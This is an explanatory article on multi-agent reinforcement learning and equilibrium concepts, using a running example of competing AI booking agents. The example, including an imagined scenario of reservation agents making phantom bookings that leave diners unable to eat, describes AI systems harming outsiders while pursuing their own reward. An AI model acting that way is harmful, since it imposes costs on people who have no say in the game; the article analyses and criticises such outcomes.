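# Equilibria among self-interested AI agents and the limits of a single reward number

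## Background: agents, rewards and games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, for example one point for each table the agent books. When several agents act in the same environment, what each one earns usually depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interdependent choices. Its central concept is the equilibrium, roughly a combination of behaviours in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

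An equilibrium can be bad for the agents in it and for people who have no agent in the game. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an AI system can match its specification exactly, values included, and still make things worse once it acts among other systems that adapt to it. One shorthand for such complaints is that scalar reward, a single number given at each step, misses externalities. This shorthand combines three claims that need different evidence, and separating them requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

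### One agent

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent chooses an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward. The process is called "Markov" because the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what it has observed.

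An action that pays well now can leave the agent in a bad state later, so grabbing the largest reward at each step is often a mistake. The agent instead maximises its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after the current move. Because the policy and the environment can both involve chance, the agent's goal is to maximise the expected return.

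*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells. The agent earns 1 on entering the right-hand cell, where the task ends, and nothing anywhere else. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Let $V$ be the expected return from the middle cell for an agent that always moves right, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, because a failed step leaves the agent in the middle cell one step later. Solving gives $V \approx 0.976$, and the same reasoning gives 0.857 from the left-hand cell. Moving right is the best policy, and it does not depend on any other agent's behaviour.

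Every Markov decision process has a policy that no other policy beats from any state, and as Littman notes, at least one such policy is deterministic and does not vary over time. So "the best policy" has a definite meaning for a lone agent. This guarantee requires the environment's rules to stay fixed, so it does not cover environments with other agents that adapt.

### Several agents

The Markov game drops that restriction. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. It took four decades to reach AI research. Littman's own summary of the 1994 paper, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, is that it introduced the model to that community. A Markov game has these parts:

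- A set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$.
- A set of states. In a restaurant booking system, a state might record which tables are free and which reservations each agent holds.
- A set of actions for each agent, such as reserving a table, releasing one or waiting. One action from every agent makes up a joint action.
- A transition rule $T$, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action.
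- A reward function $R_i$ for each agent $i$, which also takes the joint action as an input.
- A discount factor $\gamma$.
- A probability distribution over starting states.

All agents see the state and move at the same time. When $n = 1$, the game reduces to a Markov decision process. With more agents, the only differences are that a joint action replaces the single action and a list of rewards, one per agent, replaces the single reward. Garrido-Merchán traces everything hard about learning among several agents to these two changes.

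Agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ is now

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the joint action at step $t$ and $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents together. The others' policies enter this formula by two routes. Their actions affect agent $i$'s reward directly, and they also steer the environment into states that agent $i$ must then deal with. Agent $i$ controls one policy out of $n$, so its return is a property of the whole group.

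In a game, a policy's quality can be judged only against a particular opponent. In his 1994 experiments, Littman trained programs to play a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. One program used Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates the return from each action in each state, and practised for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. It then won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent, but only 26.1% against a simple opponent that Littman wrote by hand. Littman also froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and against this challenger the policy won no games. The policy and the rules were the same in all three tests. Littman attributed the 26.1% result partly to luck, since a slightly different hand-written opponent could have reversed it, but that is further evidence that the result depends on the opponent.

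### When other agents count as environment

The simplest way to train an agent among others is to ignore the game and treat everyone else as part of the scenery. Under one condition this is exactly right. Suppose every agent except $i$ keeps to a fixed policy. Agent $i$ can then average over what the others will do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

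Here $a_{-i}$ means the actions of every agent except $i$, and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that their policies produce those actions in state $s$. The same averaging turns $R_i$ into a reward that depends only on the state and agent $i$'s own action. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán states this as a formal proposition and adds that the optimal policy of the reduced problem is agent $i$'s best response, meaning a policy that maximises its return while the other agents keep their policies fixed.

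"Fixed" here means that the rule stays the same, though the actions it produces can vary. For example, a booking agent that retaliates for a week after a rival misbehaves is following a fixed rule with a memory. The reduction still works if the state includes that memory. If agent $i$ cannot observe the memory, part of the state is hidden and the problem is harder.

The condition fails whenever two agents learn at the same time, because each improvement in one agent's policy alters the probabilities and rewards that the other is trying to estimate. The proof that Q-learning converges then no longer applies, but the method can still perform well. Littman also trained a Q-learning program against a copy of itself, and the resulting policy won 76.3% of its games against the hand-written opponent, the best score of the four policies he tested. But it too won no games against a challenger trained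 to exploit it.

Deploying an agent can break the condition even if the agent stopped learning long ago. Trivedi and colleagues stress that people, institutions and other algorithms watch a deployed policy and adjust to it, so the transition probabilities the agent faces come to depend on its own policy. The underlying rule $T$ may be unchanged, but the other players' policies have changed, and so have the averages in the formula above. Littman called the single-agent view "solipsistic" in the abstract of his 1994 paper, and Trivedi and colleagues apply the same word to how most AI systems are built and tested today.

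### The booking example

Trivedi and colleagues open their paper with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people are unable to dine. The story isn't evidence, but a two-agent version of it is simple enough to work out by hand.

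Two booking agents share a reservation system. Each acts for a deployer, the person or organisation that chose and sent it, and each is either restrained or aggressive. If both are restrained, they earn 3 each. If only one is aggressive, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both are aggressive, they earn 1 each. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, and the numbers are the ones Garrido-Merchán uses. The example adds a group of outsiders, such as diners who have no agent, who lose 2 for each aggressive agent. Outsiders are not players because they choose nothing, and neither agent's reward includes their loss.

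| Joint action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outsiders | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrained | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Only agent 1 aggressive | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Only agent 2 aggressive | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Both aggressive | 1 | 1 | −4 | −2 |

This is a Markov game with one state and one step, so each agent's return is its single reward. Suppose agent 2 is restrained with probability $q$. Agent 1 then expects $3q$ from restraint and $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$ from aggression. Aggression's expected reward is higher by $1 + q$, which is positive for every $q$, so aggression is always the best response. But agent 1's return from aggression still depends on agent 2, and falls from 5 if agent 2 is certain to be restrained to 1 if agent 2 is certain to be aggressive. In many other games, the best response also changes when the other player's policy does, so an agent can end up with the wrong policy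 as well as a worse return.

Welfare is the sum of the payoffs of everyone affected, including outsiders. Garrido-Merchán sums only the players' payoffs, which would give 6, 5 and 2 for zero, one and two aggressive agents. Including outsiders gives 6, 3 and −2. Some authors prefer to judge an outcome by the payoff of whoever does worst. If the outsiders count as one party, that measure gives 0, −2 and −4, which ranks the outcomes in the same order.

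A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Going from joint aggression to joint restraint is a Pareto improvement because each agent gains 2 and the outsiders avoid a loss of 4. Going from a lone aggressor to joint restraint raises welfare from 3 to 6 but is not a Pareto improvement, because the aggressor drops from 5 to 3.

An externality is an effect of an agent's action on others that is not included in the agent's own reward. When agent 1 turns aggressive against a restrained rival, it gains 2, while the rival loses 3 and the outsiders lose 2. Against an aggressive rival, it gains only 1, while the rival loses 4 and the outsiders again lose 2. The rival's loss is part of the rival's own reward, so a designer who trained both agents on the sum of their rewards would account for it. That sum would still leave out the harm to outsiders.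 In this example the outsiders would be safe anyway, because the agents' total is highest when both are restrained. But if joint aggression gave each agent 4, the agents' total would rise from 6 to 8, and a designer looking only at that total would choose aggression, even though welfare would fall from 6 to 4.

### Three meanings of "scalar reward misses externalities"

The complaint can mean that the reward counts the wrong people's interests. Each booking agent's reward covers its own side and leaves out the rival and the diners. The fault then lies in what the designer chose to include in the reward. A reward equal to welfare would also be a single number, and under it an agent that turned aggressive against a restrained rival would score 3, where restraint would have scored 6.

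It can also mean that the designer wrote the reward for a world that changes once the system is deployed. Trivedi and colleagues measure this as the gap between the return a policy earns on historical data and the return it earns after others have responded to it. Suppose a deployer tests an aggressive agent on records of a restrained rival, and it earns 5. After release the rival turns aggressive too and the same policy earns 1, so the gap is 4. The reward can also stop measuring what the designer intended. For example, a confirmed seat is a fair stand-in for a dinner only until restaurants start to overbook. These problems and harm to outsiders can each occur without the other. If the rival never reacted, the gap would be zero, but the rival would still lose 3 and the diners 2. The San Francisco story illustrates both faults vividly, but because they occur together, it is hard to tell from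 it which one causes the damage.

The remaining claim is that a single number cannot express the goal because it has too few dimensions, regardless of whose interests it covers or whether the world responds to the agent. In the table's welfare column, one unit of an agent's earnings cancels one unit of loss to outsiders, and somebody had to choose that exchange rate. Instead of choosing a rate, a deployer might ask for two numbers, its own earnings and the effect on outsiders. Lone aggression then scores (5, −2) and joint restraint (3, 0). Neither is better on both counts, so without a rate there is no ranking for an agent to maximise. Defenders of scalar reward appeal here to the reward hypothesis, the view that maximising one expected cumulative number can capture any goal. If they are right, this claim fails even for a system whose designer counted the wrong interests or misjudged how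 the world would respond.

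## How equilibrium is defined

In the booking example, aggression is each agent's best response whatever its rival does, so either designer could predict the outcome without knowing anything about the other agent. Most games are harder to predict because each agent's best response depends on the other's policy, so neither can be worked out on its own. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the other's.

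### Nash equilibrium

The standard definition comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, required every player's policy to be a best response to the policies that the other players are using. Let $u_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff in a single-round game when the agents use the policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$ and choose independently of each other. The combination $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

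$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\geq\; u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*)$$

To test an outcome, ask of each agent whether it could gain by switching alone. The booking example has four cells to test:

| Joint action | Agent 1's gain from switching | Agent 2's gain from switching | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrained | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | No |
| Only agent 1 aggressive | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | No |
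| Only agent 2 aggressive | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 | No |
| Both aggressive | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Yes |

An agent always earns more from aggression than from restraint, so policies that mix the two actions add no further equilibria. Mutual aggression is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and its welfare of −2 is the lowest in the game.

The two agents would gain 2 each if they switched to restraint together, but the inequality only covers one agent switching at a time. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) bases its theory on the absence of coalitions, assuming that each participant acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. The inequality also leaves out the outsiders' losses, so the equilibrium would be the same if each aggressive agent made the diners lose 200 instead of 2.

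An approximate version of the definition allows small gains. A combination of policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by switching alone:

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\geq\; u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) - \varepsilon$$

Garrido-Merchán describes this as the stopping rule of every approximate method in the field, because learning programs seldom reach an exact equilibrium. In the booking example, mutual aggression satisfies the condition with ε = 0, lone aggression needs ε of at least 1, and mutual restraint needs at least 2. Their welfare is −2, 3 and 6 respectively, so in this example outcomes closer to equilibrium have lower welfare. Garrido-Merchán also warns that even when ε is small, an approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one, and its payoffs can differ from those of every exact equilibrium by much more than ε.

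### Why policies need to include chance

Some games have no equilibrium in which the agents choose their actions with certainty. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. If both show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails too. Next, player 2 gains by switching back to heads, and then player 1 does as well, so both show heads again. In each of the four possible combinations, one player gains by switching, so none of them is an equilibrium.

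Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability $q$. Player 1's expected payoff is $2q - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails. If these payoffs differ, player 1 will choose the better option with certainty, and player 2 will want to respond with certainty too, which restarts the cycle. The payoffs are equal only when $q = 1/2$. The same reasoning applies to player 1's probability of showing heads, so in the only equilibrium both players show heads half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.

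At that point neither player gains anything from randomising. Aumann (1987) observes in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that a player has to randomise only to keep the others from deviating. A machine learning algorithm that always picks the action with the highest estimated return therefore can't represent a solution such as "heads half the time". Garrido-Merchán notes that such an algorithm will keep cycling throughout training, and that a flat learning curve in such a run is a sign of cycling, although it may look like convergence.

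Once policies can include chance, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. Nash's 1951 proof builds a rule that adjusts policies and then shows that some combination of policies is left alone by it. For each action $a$ of agent $i$, let $g_i(a)$ be the gain from switching to that action for certain, or zero if switching would not help. The rule moves probability towards the actions that offer a gain:

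$$\pi_i'(a) = \frac{\pi_i(a) + g_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(b)}$$

Suppose both booking agents start out equally likely to choose restraint or aggression. Each expects 2.25 from its current policy, 1.5 from restraint and 3 from aggression. An agent would gain only by switching to aggression, and the gain would be 0.75, so the rule raises the probability of aggression from 0.5 to $1.25/1.75 \approx 0.71$. If both agents are already certain to choose aggression, neither can gain by switching and the rule changes nothing.

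The combinations that the rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule leaves a combination unchanged. Each agent uses at least one action that earns no more than the agent's average, so that action's gain is zero. If any of the agent's other gains were positive, the denominator would be above 1 and that action's probability would shrink. It does not shrink, so every gain is zero and the combination is an equilibrium.

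Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some combination unchanged, because it applies to any continuous rule that maps a solid, bounded shape (such as a filled square) into itself. With two agents and two actions each, the possible pairs of probabilities fill a square. If the agents could not randomize, only the four corners would be possible and the theorem would not apply. Matching pennies, for example, would then have no equilibrium. The theorem proves that an equilibrium exists, but repeated adjustment may never reach one, and finding one can take a great deal of computation.

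### Equilibrium from every state

In a Markov game, a policy also specifies what an agent would do in states that play may never reach, and a bad equilibrium can depend on those actions. For example, a booking agent's policy might be to jam the whole reservation system if a rival ever takes a table at a certain restaurant, even though this would greatly reduce the agent's own reward. If the rival stays away, the agent never has to jam the system, so the two policies can form a Nash equilibrium from the starting state. But if the rival did take the table, the agent would do better not to jam the system.

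Markov perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. Each agent's policy depends only on the current state, and no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state $s$, whether or not play ever gets there:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \;\geq\; V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \quad \text{for every } s,\ i \text{ and } \pi_i'$$

With one agent, this is just the definition of an optimal policy.

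Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper contained an existence proof as well as the model, as Solan and Vieille recount. It covers two-player zero-sum games, and its method resembles the usual way to solve a one-agent problem. Start with a guess $V(s)$ of what each state is worth to agent 1. At a given state, every joint action then has a total worth, made up of its immediate reward and the discounted worth of the next state. These totals form the payoff table of a one-round game. Replace the old guess with the most that agent 1 can guarantee in that game, and repeat until the guesses satisfy

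$$V(s) = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Each repetition cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses approach a single answer. Garrido-Merchán works through a game that alternates between two states whatever the players do. In state 0 they play matching pennies, which is worth 0. In state 1 they play another one-round game, which is worth 1 to agent 1. With γ = 0.9, the equations are $V(0) = 0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1) = 1 + 0.9\,V(0)$, so $V(0)$ is about 4.74 and $V(1)$ is about 5.26. In *Stochastic games have a value*, Mertens and Neyman (1982) showed that zero-sum games without discounting also have a value if they have finitely many states and actions.

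The booking example, like most commercial settings, is not zero-sum. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi proved, in separate papers, that every discounted Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a Markov perfect equilibrium, again by a fixed-point argument. Shapley's step-by-step method does not extend to games that aren't zero-sum, because it requires a single number for what each one-round game is worth to an agent, and these games can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

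### Acting on a shared signal

A Nash equilibrium requires agents to make their random choices independently. Drivers at a crossroads do better than they would by choosing independently, because they can all see the traffic light. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows for such signals.

Suppose a mediator draws a joint action at random from a distribution σ that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation when the others follow theirs. For every agent $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

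$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i}) \left[ u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \right] \geq 0$$

The recommendation gives an agent some evidence about what the others will do, and the sum reflects that evidence. If the mediator draws each agent's recommendation independently, the recommendations provide no such evidence and the condition reduces to Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also a correlated equilibrium.

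Both Aumann and Garrido-Merchán illustrate the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The payoffs are:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria without chance, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 9. It also has a mixed equilibrium. If driver 2 swerves with probability $p$, driver 1 expects $6p + 2(1-p)$ from swerving and $7p$ from going straight. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, where each driver expects 4.67 and the total is 9.33. Its weakness is that both drivers go straight one time in nine.

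A shared signal can rule out that crash. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to swerve with probability 1/2, only driver 1 with probability 1/4, and only driver 2 with probability 1/4, and tells any driver not told to swerve to go straight. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so going straight earns 7 and swerving earns only 6. A driver who hears "swerve" infers a 2/3 probability that the other will swerve too. Obeying then earns $\frac{2}{3} \times 6 + \frac{1}{3} \times 2 = 4.67$ and going straight earns $\frac{2}{3} \times 7 = 4.67$, so disobeying gains nothing.

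| Equilibrium | Both swerve | One swerves | Neither swerves | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 9.33 |
| Aumann's signal | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 10 |
| Signal described above | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 10.5 |

Garrido-Merchán confirmed that 10.5 is the highest total in any correlated equilibrium of this game. If both drivers swerved, their total would be 12, but if the mediator recommended that outcome more often, a driver told to swerve would be confident enough that the other would swerve too, and would go straight instead.

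Signals help agents coordinate, but they don't remove an incentive that exists whatever the others do. In the booking example, an agent told to be restrained gains by being aggressive whatever it infers about its rival, so a correlated equilibrium can never recommend restraint. Aumann makes the same point about a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different numbers.

Aumann also offers a reason to expect correlated equilibrium. The usual case for Nash equilibrium is circular, since each player has reason to play its part only if it believes the other will. Aumann assumes instead that every player maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, and that this fact is common knowledge. If all players also start from the same prior probabilities, their actions must form a correlated equilibrium. The result depends on this shared prior, and Aumann constructs a zero-sum game in which two players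 with different priors both expect to win 3. Programs that different companies trained on different data may well not share a prior, so the argument gives less reason to expect equilibrium among them.

Coarse correlated equilibrium asks less of the agents. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, credits it to Moulin and Vial in 1978. Each agent has to decide before it hears its recommendation whether to follow the mediator or to commit to one fixed action $a_i'$. No agent may gain by committing:

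$$\sum_{a} \sigma(a) \left[ u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \right] \geq 0$$

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the mediator always recommends the same action to both players, choosing each of the three with probability 1/3. If both follow the recommendations, every round is a tie and both earn 0. A player who instead commits to any single action faces rock, paper and scissors equally often and also earns 0 on average, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will play rock too and can win by playing paper. The game's only correlated equilibrium gives equal probability to all nine joint actions.

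Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can differ only when an agent has at least three actions. With two actions, committing to one changes what an agent does only when the other was recommended, so the two conditions are the same. Mutual aggression is therefore also the only coarse correlated equilibrium of the booking example. In larger games, the difference matters for AI agents because, as Hartline explains, many standard learning algorithms limit only an agent's regret about not having played one fixed action throughout, and their play approaches coarse correlated equilibrium.

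### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

So far the booking agents have met only once. Suppose they meet every Friday and each can see what the other did before. If both know which Friday is the last, both are still aggressive every time. On the last Friday, restraint can't earn a later reward, so both are aggressive. Restraint on the Friday before therefore earns no later reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier Friday. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that aggression in every round is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end.

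If there is no known end, a threat can work. Let each agent follow the policy known as grim trigger: be restrained until the rival is aggressive, then be aggressive forever. While both are restrained, each earns 3 per round, for a return of $3/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that breaks the pattern earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a return of $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Restraint is at least as good when

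$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \geq 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \iff 3 \geq 5(1-\gamma) + \gamma \iff \gamma \geq \frac{1}{2}$$

With γ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and breaking the pattern is worth 5.67. With γ = 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and breaking the pattern is worth 6.5. If γ is the probability that the agents will meet again, an even chance of another round is enough to sustain restraint. The threat is also credible, because once retaliation begins, aggression is each agent's best response to the other's aggression. An agent can always secure 1 per round by being aggressive, so no harsher punishment is possible, and no threat can sustain permanent restraint when γ is below 1/2.

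Milder threats sustain restraint only if agents are more patient. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's previous action, punishes for only one round at a time. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the best way to exploit it is to alternate between aggression and restraint, which yields more than steady restraint until γ reaches 2/3. At γ = 0.6, alternating yields 7.81 and steady restraint yields 7.5, so two tit-for-tat agents are not in equilibrium, although two grim-trigger agents are.

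The agents could also take turns being aggressive, one each week, and retaliate permanently against any agent that is aggressive out of turn. The agent whose turn it is to be restrained expects 0 this week, 5 the next, and so on, which is worth $5\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. If it broke the pattern, it would earn 1 every week, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/4, a lower threshold than permanent restraint requires.

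Grim trigger and turn-taking both require memory. The repeated booking game has a single state, so a policy that depends only on the state must behave the same way every week, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium is aggression in every round. Restraint becomes possible when past actions count as part of the state. Garrido-Merchán therefore concludes that an experiment comparing an algorithm with memory to one without it compares their available policies as much as how they learn.

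### The folk theorem

The patterns of play above are a few of infinitely many. An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can, which is 1 in the booking example. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the agents can achieve it as a weighted average of the outcomes in the payoff table. The general result, called the folk theorem, concerns feasible combinations that give each player more than its minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that for any such combination in a two-player game, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields exactly those average payoffs per round. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, which means that no player gains by departing from it after any history of play, including a history of broken agreements.

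If the booking agents are patient enough, their equilibrium payoffs therefore include (3, 3), but also (1.01, 1.01) and the lopsided (4.3, 1.01). The pair (4.9, 1.01) is impossible only because no mixture of the four outcomes produces it.

The main difficulty in the proof is making punishment credible, since punishing a rival can hurt the punisher more than the target. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, any departure from the agreed pattern leads both players to hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a set number of rounds, after which they return to the pattern. A player that refuses to take part restarts the count and so postpones its own return to better payoffs.

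The theorem can fail with three or more players. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each choose between two actions, and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. All three always receive the same payoff, so the punishers can't be rewarded without also rewarding the offender. The theorem holds again if the feasible payoffs are varied enough for players to be rewarded separately, a condition Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. A team of agents trained on one shared reward does not meet this condition.

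The version above assumes that every agent sees what the others did. If a booking agent sees only that tables are gone and can't tell who took them, it will sometimes retaliate against an innocent rival, and the agents must weigh the deterrent against the harm from these mistakes. A known final round doesn't necessarily rule out the same payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a long but finite game can come close to any of them if each of two players suspects, with even a tiny probability, that the other is a type that will punish even when doing so lowers its own payoff. Which payoffs emerge depends on the kind of irrational opponent the players suspect.

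### Equilibrium and the quality of outcomes

When a researcher reports that some agents reached equilibrium, the statement means that no agent could do better by changing its policy alone. It gives little information about how well anyone did. With a discount factor of at least 1/2, the repeated booking game has all of these equilibria, among many others:

| Pattern | Each agent's long-run average | Outsiders per round | Welfare per round | Discount factor needed |
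|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aggressive | 1 | −4 | −2 | Any |
| Taking turns | 2.5 | −2 | 3 | At least 1/4 |
| Always restrained | 3 | 0 | 6 | At least 1/2 |

The rewards and rules are the same in every row. Two laboratories could both truthfully report an equilibrium in this game, even if one had found the best outcome and the other the worst. In any equilibrium, each agent averages at least its minmax payoff, because otherwise it could gain by switching strategies. The outsiders, who cannot retaliate, have no guaranteed minimum, and their losses depend on which equilibrium the agents reach.

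Games with a single round can have the same problem. In one of Nash's examples from 1951, two players each pick one of two options and receive 1 each if they choose alike and −10 each if they do not. Both ways of matching are equilibria. It is also an equilibrium for each player to choose by tossing a coin, which gives each an average of −4.5. Equilibrium is a property of the combination of policies, not of each policy separately. If each player follows its part of a different matching equilibrium, both receive −10. This is a real danger when the two agents come from different designers. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because all their equilibria give the same payoffs and the players can safely follow policies from different equilibria.

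Even a unique equilibrium can be a poor outcome. The only equilibrium of the single-round booking game is mutual aggression, although both agents and the diners would be better off under mutual restraint. A designer who sets equilibrium as the goal for these agents is in effect choosing mutual aggression. Garrido-Merchán judges the same payoff table by several criteria, including total payoff and the payoff of the worse-off agent. Only one of them, the amount each agent can guarantee itself, leads to the equilibrium outcome.

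## Which equilibria can be computed and which learning reaches

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but its fixed-point argument gives no efficient way to find one. Someone who knows the whole payoff table could compute an equilibrium in advance, or the agents could reach one by repeatedly adjusting to each other. Both methods work for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, but for Nash equilibria they work only in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games.

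### Why Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists use this as a rough boundary of what is practical. To argue that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, they usually show that such an algorithm would also solve satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each variable. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, notes that the standard techniques fail for problems that always have a solution. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the answer to whether one exists is always yes and can't be used to tell whether a formula is satisfiable.

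Complexity theorists instead compare Nash equilibrium with a problem called End-of-a-Line. It involves a network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street in and at most one street out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. You start at a junction with a street out and no street in. The line that begins there must stop somewhere, so the network has at least one other end, and the task is to find one. You have no map. Each junction is a string of $m$ bits, and two small circuits compute the next junction and the previous one. With $m = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ junctions. Following the line always works, but it can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every pair of circuits.

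PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to this class because the Lemke-Howson algorithm finds one by following a line of this kind. In the 2000s, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen and Deng, proved that End-of-a-Line can also be translated into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, even for two players. The problem is therefore PPAD-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time.

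Hartline argues that if algorithms cannot generally find Nash equilibria, people and markets cannot either, since they too turn inputs into outputs by some process. This inference is sound for the worst case, but it doesn't show that the games people play are hard to solve. The booking game, for example, took four comparisons.

### Correlated equilibrium by linear programming

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to inequalities on weighted sums of the same unknowns, and it can be solved in polynomial time. The conditions for correlated equilibrium are inequalities of this kind, with the probabilities of the cells in the payoff table as the unknowns.

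In the game of chicken, let $x$ be the probability that the mediator tells both drivers to swerve, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the probabilities that it tells only driver 1 or only driver 2 to swerve, and $z$ the probability that it tells neither. The drivers obey if

$$2y_1 \geq x, \qquad 2y_2 \geq x, \qquad y_2 \geq 2z, \qquad y_1 \geq 2z$$

The total payoff is $12x + 9(y_1 + y_2)$. Adding the first two inequalities gives $x \leq y_1 + y_2$, so $x$ is at most 1/2. The total is therefore at most $12x + 9(1-x) = 9 + 3x \leq 10.5$, which is the maximum that Garrido-Merchán found. A Nash equilibrium also requires the drivers to choose independently, which here means $xz = y_1y_2$. A linear program cannot include that equation because it multiplies unknowns.

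Two agents with 100 actions each give 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 obedience conditions, which is a routine size. But the table grows quickly with the number of agents. Forty agents with two actions each have about a trillion joint actions.

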